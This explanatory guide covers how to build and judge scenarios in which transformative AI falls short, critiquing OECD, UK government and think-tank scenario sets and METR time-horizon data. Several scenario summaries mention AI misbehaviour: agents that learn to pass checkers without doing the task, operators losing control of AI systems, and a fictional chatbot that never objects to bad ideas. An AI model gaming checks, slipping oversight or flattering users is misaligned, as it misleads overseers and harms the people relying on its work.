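# How to Build and Test Scenarios in Which Transformative AI Falls Short

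## What a low-impact scenario is

A low-impact scenario describes a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) has, by a stated date, much less effect than someone expected. The expectation may come from an AI developer, an investor, a government department or a panel of forecasters. The writer has to state it, because "little effect" means nothing without a comparison. In December 2026 the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved well-known open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. The writer of a low-impact scenario today therefore starts from capable, widely used systems and mainly has to explain why their effects stay small.

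### Scenarios, forecasts and stress tests

A scenario describes what would follow if certain things were true. A forecast is a judgement of how likely something is or what value a quantity will probably take. A stress test assumes a scenario and checks whether a plan, a policy or a balance sheet would survive it.

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.4% in 2027. Its economists assumed that the boom in demand for AI would moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz would resume by March. This is a forecast, despite its conditions, because the IMF expects them to hold. In a scenario, by contrast, an economist might suppose that orders for AI chips fall by half in 2027 and trace the effects on chipmakers, on the countries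 that supply them and on the bonds that technology firms have sold, without holding any view on whether orders will fall. A pension fund that works out whether it could still pay its pensioners after such a fall is running a stress test. Central banks take care to distinguish scenarios from forecasts. In the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), which concerns lending and investment outside the public exchanges, the Bank's staff describe a hypothetical shock and state that it is not a forecast.

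Evidence that an event is improbable counts directly against a forecast of it, but much less against a scenario. A scenario fails when its consequences do not follow from its premises or when its premises cannot all be true at once. The drawback is that readers may not learn how seriously to take a scenario. For instance, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) excludes estimates of likelihood from its scope.

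Halving the expected gain from AI in a forecast does not by itself produce a useful scenario. Most forecasting models carry past trends forward, and their users can adjust an assumption to get a high, a middle and a low result. All three results still share one fixed view of how the system works, which is why, according to the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), such models become less reliable over longer periods. Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, similarly complained in *Scenarios* (1985) that many scenarios merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and that managers could do nothing with them.

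Scenario planning began with the study of nuclear war. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, told brief stories about how nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the magazine strategy+business. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and Shell's planners drew on its expertise for their first long-term studies, according to *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Polytechnique Insights). In 1967 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined an exercise there that looked ahead to the year 2000 and questioned whether growth could continue forever. Shell began trying scenarios in 1971, and in 1973 it recommended them to the whole group and phased out its six-year planning system. One family of Wack's 1972 scenarios placed a disruption of the oil supply in 1975. It happened in the autumn of 1973, and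 the method became famous for having come close. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, treats much of this fame as myth-making and presents the scenarios partly as a way to influence managers, governments and the public. Wilkinson and Kupers argued in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's practice was never really about prediction.

### What AI would fall short of

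Transformative AI is a common benchmark for high expectations of AI. It means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Such AI would not have to match people at everything. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has collected several versions of the definition, gives the example of specialised systems that revolutionise energy production.

The definitions differ on whether AI must actually cause such a change or only be capable of it. Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defines transformative AI as AI that would bring about such a change if widely deployed. In 2019, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise required only the potential for a broad and practically irreversible change. Convergence Analysis requires AI that actually causes one. A system that could do most office work but was legally barred from offices would be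 transformative under the first two definitions but not the third. Surveys often ask when AI will be as good as humans at some large share of tasks, commonly between 80% and 100%. The answers estimate when AI will reach that capability, which could be quite different from when society changes. Convergence Analysis warns that the creation of transformative AI, its deployment and the transformation of society may happen at different times, with great uncertainty about the gaps.

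A low-impact scenario therefore need not deny that transformative AI will ever exist. It could describe a disappointing 2030 and leave 2045 open.

Besides an expectation and a date, the writer needs a baseline, which is the starting level of capability, use or output against which the writer measures change. One widely quoted measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured it on software engineering tasks. The Government Office for Science reports that, at a success rate of about 50%, METR's figure rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The AI system may need far less time than the human expert. However, a system that fails half the time needs someone to check its work, and success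 at programming does not imply the same autonomy in other fields.

These figures show how quickly a baseline can go out of date. Someone writing in March 2024 might have imagined a scenario of slow progress in which the time horizon reached one hour by 2030. Within two years, the measured time horizon was twelve hours. The scenario would have been wrong about capability, regardless of AI's effect on the economy.

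### Three ways of falling short

For AI to change society on a large scale, systems have to be capable enough, people have to use them for work that matters, and that use has to change what the economy produces. Low impact can result from failing to meet any one of these conditions.

AI systems may reach a plateau, where they stop improving or nearly stop. In the "Plateau" scenario of *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, a shortage of data limits progress, models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning, and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. The detail about reasoning now looks wrong, given models' results in mathematics in 2026, but a plateau could still begin at a higher level of ability. A plateau also doesn't guarantee low impact, because people can keep finding uses for existing systems. Progress slows in two of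 the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, and in one of them AI still displaces a considerable number of workers.

The second possibility is that capable systems exist but few people use them for anything important. Laws may forbid it, customers may distrust the results, or a human may be cheaper. Adoption means how widely people use AI, for which tasks, and with how much autonomy. If a billion people ask a chatbot for recipes and help with letters, adoption is wide but shallow. A scenario can therefore include today's user numbers and still have low adoption for important tasks.

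Finally, people may use AI widely and heavily while total output hardly moves. The usual explanation is a bottleneck, a task that AI does not speed up and that limits the output of the whole process. Suppose that architects draw up plans ten times faster, but the planning office can approve only as many buildings a year as before. The town gets no more houses, even though the architects have fully adopted AI and the software works. Similarly, wide use of AI need not change employment much. When the Government Office for Science revised its scenarios in 2026, it separated labour displacement from adoption so as not to confuse how widely people use AI with how that use affects employment.

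An observer could tell these cases apart. On a plateau, time horizons stop lengthening. If adoption fails, time horizons lengthen but serious use stays flat. If bottlenecks dominate, capability and use both rise but output statistics do not rise with them. One failure can also cause another. If customers see little extra output, they will pay less, developers will have less to spend on the next generation of systems, and improvement may slow even though the technology could still advance.

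### AI-Fizzle and its critics

An early named version of the idea is "AI-Fizzle", which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak introduced in *Five Worlds of AI* in 2023. They modeled their list on Russell Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five possible worlds, one for each way the central open questions about computational difficulty and cryptography might turn out. In two of the other AI worlds, there is a revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, for good (Futurama) or ill (AI-Dystopia). In the remaining two, AI outgrows its dependence on humans and turns out benevolent (Singularia) or fatal (Paperclipalypse). Aaronson and Barak assigned no probabilities to the worlds and thought reality might be a mixture of them.

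In AI-Fizzle, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still replaces some jobs and raises productivity, but it falls short of the expectations of the time. Aaronson and Barak compare it to nuclear power, whose early promise remained mostly unrealised decades later. They mention two ways this could happen. AI could fall short for social and political reasons more than technical ones, as many people would argue nuclear power did. Or the data and computation that AI needs could grow so steeply with performance and reliability that humans remain better value for most jobs.

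Some readers objected that the scheme sorts futures by their outcomes. Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures, each either true or false, and a cryptographer can reason from any one of them, but AI-Fizzle doesn't correspond to any single fact about the world. Futures that share only a disappointing result get the same label, and two futures that differ only in one person's decision could get different ones. Choosing five vivid and distant examples also makes the boundaries look clearer than they are. Aaronson and Barak had already conceded part of this, noting that AI's impact will depend on a mix of mathematics, computing power, discoveries, and social and legal matters.

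The objection seems right for anyone who has to act on a scenario. Aaronson and Barak write that regulation is not terribly important in AI-Fizzle, which is plausible if the technology has hit a technical or economic limit. But if AI fizzled because governments blocked it, regulation was the decisive factor, and a change of government could end the fizzle within a year. These cases lead to opposite conclusions about regulation, so a single label cannot serve for both. The label is more useful when only the result matters, such as when a finance ministry wants to know how its budget would look without the extra growth.

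Later usage has made the term even less precise. The online forum LessWrong defines AI-Fizzle as futures in which nobody ever creates transformative AI, and adds that AI's overall effect stays below that of the industrial or computer revolution. Under Epoch's definition these are different conditions, since a transformative system could exist without being used. The original essay also described disappointment relative to current expectations, which doesn't require that transformative AI never arrive.

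### Why people who expect large effects write them

In the foreword to the UK scenarios, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. The set still includes Slow Burn, a scenario in which AI causes less disruption than expected. This is consistent with her foreword, and Wack's team at Shell did much the same half a century earlier.

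By 1973 the Shell planners regarded a disruption of the oil market as certain. They still wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which it arrived 5 or 15 years late, though they considered both illusions. The delays matched the time it took to bring a new oil facility into service and to pay one off, respectively. Wack explained that the purpose was to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that did not come. Planners for AI can likewise ask what a government would waste if it retrained a million clerks whose jobs then lasted another fifteen years. Lenders have a similar interest, because a two-year delay can ruin even a bank that believes in AI. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that the largest technology firms would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It judged that the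 boom was supporting growth and also making the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, as Dow Jones reported in *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Writing out the unwelcome future also exposes assumptions. In 1972 Wack's team described a world in which oil stayed plentiful and Shell could carry on as before. They called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it needed three extremely unlikely things to happen at once, which let managers who had taken continuity for granted see what it depended on. One of the three was a run of discoveries. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province about a 30% chance of yielding the reserves required. If three such provinces were independent, the chance of all three succeeding would be less than 3%.

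The team wrote this scenario to discredit it. Someone convinced that AI will transform society could likewise write a low-impact scenario that needs three miracles, and overlook one that needs only slow planning offices. It is safer for the scenario to be written, or at least criticized, by someone who thinks low impact is likely.

Low-impact scenarios are also useful to forecasters. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, partly because it helps to find the right questions to forecast. A plan that works in every scenario needs no probabilities, but if a plan succeeds only when AI transforms the economy, someone has to judge how likely that is. When a forecaster gives a 90% chance to large effects by 2035, a written low-impact scenario describes part of the remaining 10% in enough detail for people in 2035 to agree on whether it happened.

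## Setting the baseline, the measure and the date

People can later agree on whether a scenario happened only if its writer specified at the start what falls short, of which expectation, on which measure, and by when. "AI disappoints by 2030" specifies only the date. An investor who expected AI firms to triple their profits and a minister who expected shorter hospital queues could disagree in 2030 about whether it had come true.

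Scenarios with numbers show how much depends on the choice of baseline, measure and date. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2026, describes four futures for AI in 2030: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and presents all four as plausible, without giving probabilities.

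### The OECD's two slow futures

In Progress Stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They are easier to use and people keep finding uses for them, but they still invent facts, lose coherence on long tasks and need detailed instructions. In Progress Slows, AI systems are useful assistants for well-defined computer work that would take a person hours or days, but they still learn little after release.

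Hobbs and colleagues attached time horizons to both futures, at a 50% success rate. For Progress Stalls, they doubled the longest horizon measured in each field. In software the baseline was 137 minutes, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5. Their annex also gives 217 minutes in one place, but METR's figure is 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Doubling it gives just over four and a half hours, which they list as 4 hours. On the trend they used, horizons double every seven months, so even the stalled future includes the equivalent of seven more months of progress.

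In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, which brings software to "2 days". These are 24-hour days, since the baseline for scientific questions, 741 minutes, doubles to 1,482 minutes, which is listed as one day. Two days therefore means at least 48 hours of expert work, more than a normal working week.

| Field | Baseline | Progress Stalls, 2030 | Progress Slows, 2030 |
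|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 1 day | over 1 month |
| Mathematics | 119 minutes | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software | 137 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

How capable AI appears depends heavily on the measure. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI can handle scientific problems that take an expert a day, but it fails half the time at three-minute computer tasks.

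The plateau also depends on the success rate chosen. GPT-5 completed 26-minute software tasks 80% of the time, so at that standard the same doubling would put the plateau at 52 minutes. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks on which the model's reliability varies widely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these tasks apart in advance would get more out of the system than the 50% rate suggests.

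Whether the scenarios differ depends on the date. If we start from METR's August 2025 measurement of GPT-5 and apply the OECD's growth rules, Progress Slows and Progress Continues both give a software horizon of roughly seven hours in August 2026. The two scenarios would still be nearly the same at the end of 2026, but by mid-2030 the horizon is a few days under Progress Slows and about a month under Progress Continues.

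### What a horizon of 12 hours refutes

The Government Office for Science cites a 12-hour software horizon for February 2026, three times the figure the OECD lists for 2030. The estimate is for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the same estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, also notes that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. METR had published a figure for that model in December 2025, so on the central estimates, AI had passed the OECD's level for 2030 before the OECD published it.

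The interval is very wide, but even its lower end is above four and a half hours. Two reanalyses of METR's data raise further doubts about the numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in how long humans take on each task and found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would also move GPT-5's baseline, so it would not support the claim that AI has at most doubled its horizon since GPT-5.

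The other doubt is whether all doublings are equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the growth from 4 minutes in March 2024 look less impressive. It does not support Progress Stalls, because the rise from 137 minutes to 12 hours was entirely above the 30-minute mark.

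The stated level therefore seems to be refuted. The best software systems of 2030 could match it only if existing systems got worse or were withdrawn. The description of mathematical ability is also out of date, since the systems in Progress Stalls manage some university-level problems, while AI in 2026 has solved well-known open problems.

A plateau that starts later and higher remains possible, because no measurement from early 2026 could show that growth will continue until 2030. If we apply the OECD's rule to the February 2026 figure, AI stalls at a horizon of 24 hours instead of four and a half. It helps to publish the rule along with the number, so that readers can recompute the level when the baseline moves. The baseline may move quickly. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. By early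 March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

A plateau at 24 hours would have been hard to observe with the tests of that time. METR (2026) had just raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed humans on only five of them and estimated the rest. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a test runs out of hard tasks, scores flatten even if the systems keep improving, and an observer could mistake this for a plateau.

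METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

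So there was no general plateau by late 2026. A scenario could still have AI fall short on judgement while it keeps getting better at programming. Hobbs and colleagues sketched a similar variant of Progress Stalls, "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which systems improve at coding and mathematics but the gains do not spread to other work.

A growth rate is probably a better way to define a plateau than a level. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, far less than the horizons did. "The horizon doubles at most once between 2027 and 2030" is therefore easier to judge than "the horizon stays below 24 hours". The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people to attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

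### From "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn"

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has rewritten its low-impact scenario to fit a new baseline. The first version, AI Disappoints, appears in *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which the office developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. In June 2026 the office replaced AI Disappoints with Slow Burn.

In AI Disappoints, the systems of 2030 write decent text but make mistakes where accuracy matters. They struggle with multi-step reasoning and usually need close human oversight. A bust in 2025 causes a brief financial crisis, and investors turn to fusion energy and quantum computing. Most jobs stay as they were. Some companies avoid disclosing that their products contain AI, in case it hurts sales.

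In Slow Burn, progress continues until 2028 and then slows because of shortages of computing power and specialised data, and limits in how developers build the systems. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. It remains weak at original ideas and open-ended tasks. People use it widely but give it little autonomy, because of legal liability, public opposition and doubts about its reliability. Many office workers spend their day managing several AI agents, yet the economy gains very little.

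The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on several uncertainties, and both of these futures get a 1 for capability. The scale is relative to the time of writing, and the office warns that a 1 in the 2026 set still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The effect is stronger for adoption, where the score fell from 2 to 1 although the later narrative describes far more use. Comparing the two editions by their scores alone would therefore suggest that AI had become less widely used.

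| Score (1 to 5) | AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Access to models | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Safety or security | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | – | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The office explains in an annex that it now thinks AI is unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer, because firms could find new ways to build existing systems into their products. It lowered the adoption score to mark the least use it considers plausible by 2030. It also explains there that it raised the access score from 1 to 2 because people could still download, run and adapt open-weight models. However, the access score is 3 in the narrative and about 3 in the accompanying chart. The office's reason would fit either number, but 3 seems safer to use because the narrative describes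 widespread affordability and a narrower gap between open and closed models.

Planners need a reset like this, since a plan for 2030 has to start from the systems that exist. But if an institution replaces its disappointing scenario every few years with one that has a higher baseline, each version is dropped before its target date and nobody finds out how wrong it was. AI Disappoints should stay on the record and be judged in 2030 as originally written.

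Since the reset, every scenario in the UK set has assumed AI that is at least "substantially more capable", so the set no longer includes a future in which AI stops at roughly its 2026 level. A department that wants to test its plans against such a future has to write its own scenario. The office dropped these futures based on how likely it thought they were, a kind of judgement its report otherwise avoids.

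Both narratives also leave unclear who expected what. In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than "many expected", and in Slow Burn, there is less disruption "than expected". The closest substitute for a stated expectation is the set's middle path, in which AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030. The date matters here too, because in the outlook to 2040, Slow Burn's economic legacy could stay as modest as that of computers in the 1990s, or growth could pick up once organisations adapt.

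### Slow progress with large effects

Open Frontier, another scenario in the 2026 set, starts from almost the same technology as Slow Burn. Its capability score is also 1, and progress again slows after 2028, this time because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. But open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. Businesses can adapt these models cheaply and often give them considerable access and autonomy.

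AI capabilities fall short of expectations in both Open Frontier and Slow Burn, but the results are quite different. In Open Frontier, technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, many of whom take much lower-paid jobs elsewhere. The economy grows considerably faster. Criminals and hostile states run automated hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems altogether. A labour ministry or a cybersecurity agency would not call Open Frontier a low-impact scenario.

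AI can also do damage because people overrate it. A short story on an online forum gives an extreme example. A corporation buys an architecture firm, fires almost all the architects and sells designs through a chatbot that ignores the local climate and never objects to a bad idea. Tenants in the resulting buildings get mould and high bills. Developers keep buying because the designs are cheap, investors cover the corporation's losses, and a housing shortage leaves tenants with little choice. The same happens in other professions, until an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

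The story's author considers all this very unlikely, partly because a hostile public would probably force regulation first. The mechanism is more believable than the ending. Employers replace staff based on what they believe a system can do, and customers may be unable to judge the work or go elsewhere. Weak AI could then eliminate many jobs while adding little to output. Scenario writers therefore need to specify whether "AI changes little" refers to capability, growth, employment or harm.

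### A complete specification

The table below fills in each element for one scenario, in which AI keeps improving but British businesses adopt it slowly. The expectation comes from Augmented Growth, the most favourable of the UK's five futures, and the adoption baseline comes from evidence in the same report. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Expectation | By 2030 around half of UK businesses have adopted AI, and economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s |
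| What falls short | Adoption by businesses, and growth with it |
| What does not fall short | Capability: AI can automate most tasks of a remote worker by 2030 |
| Measures | Share of UK firms that report using AI in the official business survey; yearly growth in output per hour worked |
| Baseline | About one firm in four in 2026; average growth over 2021–2025 |
| Level at the date | At most one firm in three; average growth over 2028–2030 no more than 0.2 percentage points above the baseline |
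| Date | End of 2030 |
| Early warning of failure | The share of firms passes one third before 2029 |
| Revision | A new baseline gets a new title and date; the old version stays public for scoring in 2031 |

The measure needs the most care, because a survey may count even shallow use as adoption. According to the Government Office for Science, fewer than a third of employees in firms that use AI use it themselves. A writer who wants a stricter measure would also track depth of use, such as the share of firms that let AI complete work without review.

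One threshold can also be met without the other. If half of all firms used AI in 2030 and growth had not changed, this scenario would have failed, even though AI had fallen short of the Treasury's hopes. A scenario built on bottlenecks would describe that outcome better.

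## Generating candidate scenarios

A writer who already has one low-impact future in mind can specify it directly. Governments and think tanks usually want a set of contrasting futures, so they need a method for finding them. They may cross two axes of uncertainty, combine many uncertainties and discard the inconsistent combinations, or write a story year by year. With any of these methods, an early choice can exclude a low-impact future before anyone has asked whether it is plausible.

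### Two axes

Planners list the forces that could change the outcome and rank them by importance and uncertainty. They keep the two that rank highest on both counts, called the critical uncertainties. They draw each one as an axis between two opposite extremes, cross the axes, and write a story for each of the four quadrants. According to Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, the technique is quick and flexible, and planners often use the resulting scenarios to test medium- and long-term policies.

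The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds four scenarios from the pace of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce. With a skilled workforce, exponential progress leads to Supercharged Progress and incremental progress to Co-Pilot Economy. Without one, they lead to The Age of Displacement and Stalled Progress, respectively. AI still improves steadily in Stalled Progress, but growth is patchy because workers lack the skills to use it. None of the scenarios includes a plateau in AI progress, because the slowest pace the Forum considered was incremental improvement.

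The set also has no future in which powerful AI goes largely unused. The Age of Displacement could have been one, since AI advances quickly there while few workers know how to work with it. In the Forum's version, firms respond by automating even faster, and unemployment spikes. A sceptic could instead assume that firms without skilled workers would struggle to use AI at all. Both stories fit the quadrant, so the Forum excluded the low-impact version only when it wrote the narrative.

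Poorly chosen extremes cause a similar loss. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises planners to keep extremes clear and specific, but its example of an axis runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which combines speed with fairness. This axis leaves out slow but even adoption, in which every hospital and school gets modest tools at about the same time.

Even well-chosen axes cannot separate the three ways of falling short. Capability, adoption and effect on output can each be high or low, which makes eight combinations, but a two-axis grid has only four cells. The technique also tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present, according to FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*. During an investment boom, the easiest scenarios to write are probably a bigger boom and a crash, so scenario writers may overlook a long period in which little happens.

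### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis allows for more uncertainties, or parameters. Analysts list the possible states of each parameter, form every combination and remove the inconsistent ones. The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. Convergence Analysis estimates that straightforward reasoning can handle only about four to six parameters, and describes how two research teams worked with more.

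Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would stay enforceable as AI develops. Their variables could be combined in 486 ways, but they assessed them almost entirely one at a time, which misses effects that appear only in combination. For example, hospitals might tolerate unreliable AI if nobody could sue them, or accept strict liability if the AI were reliable, but unreliable AI and strict liability together could keep AI out of hospitals.

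Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters, which can be combined in about 15 million ways. They surveyed experts on each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. Convergence Analysis points out that such scenarios can be no more accurate than the experts' predictions. The method may also miss low-impact scenarios, because a future that few of the experts expect is unlikely to form a cluster.

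Other teams prune by judging which pairs of outcomes cannot occur together. With five uncertainties and two outcomes each, there are 32 combinations and 40 pairs to judge. Ruling out one pair removes 8 of the 32 combinations, or a quarter. An analyst who decides that very capable AI and low use cannot occur together therefore removes every scenario in which AI falls short only because people do not use it.

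### How the UK got from 32 combinations to five

GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts and built its first set quickly, to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. They defined two extreme outcomes for each. At the low extreme for capability, AI improves gradually and only answers requests under human oversight. At the high extreme, an early form of general intelligence acts without human input, including in the physical world. The team called using only two outcomes an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to limit the combinations to 32.

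The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Expert votes then helped the team choose five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. The writers then put the detail back and scored the five scenarios.

When people vote for a diverse set of scenarios, they are probably more likely to choose one low-impact scenario, because it contrasts with the rest, and less likely to choose a second. AI Disappoints scored 1 for capability, while the other four scenarios scored 3 or more. That one scenario therefore had to cover plateaus, failed adoption and bottlenecks.

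GO-Science also deliberately left out largely benign futures, because it wanted to give policymakers problems to solve. A low-impact future can be fairly benign, so GO-Science had to add problems to it. In AI Disappoints, hidden uses of AI escape scrutiny, and online addiction and polarisation get worse. Even so, when a research company showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, they preferred this one, and one participant found the others "more gloomy".

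The extremes combined several things, as in UNDP's example. The AI Disappoints scenario has a score of 1 for access, and the definition of that extreme includes higher investment in each model, but in the story investors lose interest in AI. The score fits who controls the technology but is a poor fit for the level of investment.

### What changed in 2026

The new edition has six uncertainties because it separates labour displacement from adoption. The Government Office for Science also moved constraints, such as shortages of data and computing power, from the access axis to the capability axis, where they have a more direct effect. Two extremes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, but the office describes using the elimination and the vote only for the original set. Four of the five new scenarios are revisions of old ones, so the experts' choices from 2023 still shape the set.

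The office added the fifth scenario, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. Open Frontier succeeds "AI Wild West", whose capability score the office lowered from 3 to 1.

However, the revision removed the only scenario that combined very capable AI with low use. In the first edition, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use. Accidents and misuse did serious harm, so it was not a low-impact scenario, but it showed that very capable AI may still be little used. The office merged it into Take-Off, in which most businesses use AI. In all three new scenarios with stronger AI, at least around half of businesses have adopted it.

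The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume higher capability leads to higher adoption, and that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this. The set has no scenario for departments that want to prepare for capable but little-used AI.

### How the Centre for Future Generations cut 512 combinations

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) combined morphological analysis with expert consultation to produce the five scenarios in *Advanced AI*. Their employer, the Centre for Future Generations, has published the procedure in enough detail for readers to follow the main steps in narrowing down the possible scenarios.

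The team began with 25 parameters that could change high-stakes decisions. They kept nine that were as independent as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Two concern what AI can do: whether agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps, and whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. The others concern safeguards against misuse, methods for keeping very capable AI to its developers' goals ("scalable alignment"), the US lead over China, whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest, powerful open-weight models, US–Chinese rivalry, and a binding international agreement.

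Choosing which parameters to keep matters most for low-impact scenarios. The team dropped some parameters as "upstream", meaning that they act mainly by causing others. These included the shortage of training data, the supply of chips, a global economic crisis and a public backlash, which are among the most likely causes of a disappointing outcome. The team dropped others, including rapid uptake of AI and job losses, as "downstream", meaning that they mostly follow from the rest. The nine remaining parameters can represent weak AI, but they cannot distinguish capable AI that everyone uses from capable AI that hardly anyone uses.

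Nine yes-or-no questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team examined the answers in pairs and triplets and discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

| Combination struck out | Reason | Combinations affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not speed up research; alignment is unsolved | Alignment matters less when AI is weaker | 128 |
| AI does not speed up research; US–Chinese rivalry escalates | Governments would not escalate without such gains | 128 |
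| One developer is a year ahead; the US lead is under a year; no agreement | The two leads contradict each other | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models; no large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy, and the set had to stay small | 128 |

Only the two leads contradict each other logically, and even they are compatible if the developer a year ahead is Chinese. The rule about rivalry is a doubtful judgement of plausibility. Governments escalate because of what they expect from AI, so two governments could each spend tens of billions on a technology that then disappoints them. A finance ministry might well want to examine that future.

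The team dropped the remaining two combinations because they seemed less useful to policymakers. They say outright that they did not leave out open-weight models without misuse for being unlikely. (The pairing printed beside this explanation is the opposite one, open-weight models with failed safeguards, so anyone repeating the exercise would have to decide which was meant.)

Applied literally, the four rules leave 168 of the 256 combinations in which AI speeds up its own research and only 42 of the 256 in which it does not. These counts are not probabilities, but they show how little variety was left among the slower scenarios when the team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types.

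Dropping futures as irrelevant also limits what readers can infer from the set. If a set omits calm futures because they teach policymakers little, their absence isn't evidence that they are unlikely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, yet lists as a key takeaway that non-disruptive scenarios are unlikely. That may be true, but it needs support from outside the set. Relevance also depends on the user. A think tank concerned with catastrophic misuse can reasonably leave out a future without such misuse, while a treasury that has counted on growth from AI may need to include it.

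A group of 20 outside experts, including Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, could point out missing futures. Hobbs and Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD's scenarios, also contributed, and Docherty had advised GO-Science on its first set. The UK, OECD and Centre for Future Generations sets therefore overlap in people as well as in method, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

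### Plateau and its two endings

The Centre published five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. It presents them on just two axes, fast or gradual progress and centralised or decentralised development, although it did not build them that way.

In Plateau, once training data runs short, developers train AI agents by trial and error, using software to check the results. This works for narrow tasks, but each field needs its own checker, and the agents often learn to pass the check without doing the task. A trade war makes American data centres more expensive, and investors hold back. By late 2026 progress has levelled off, and developers concentrate on smaller, cheaper models that run on phones and laptops. In early 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, bets on one last training run, with five times the computing power of any public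 model so far.

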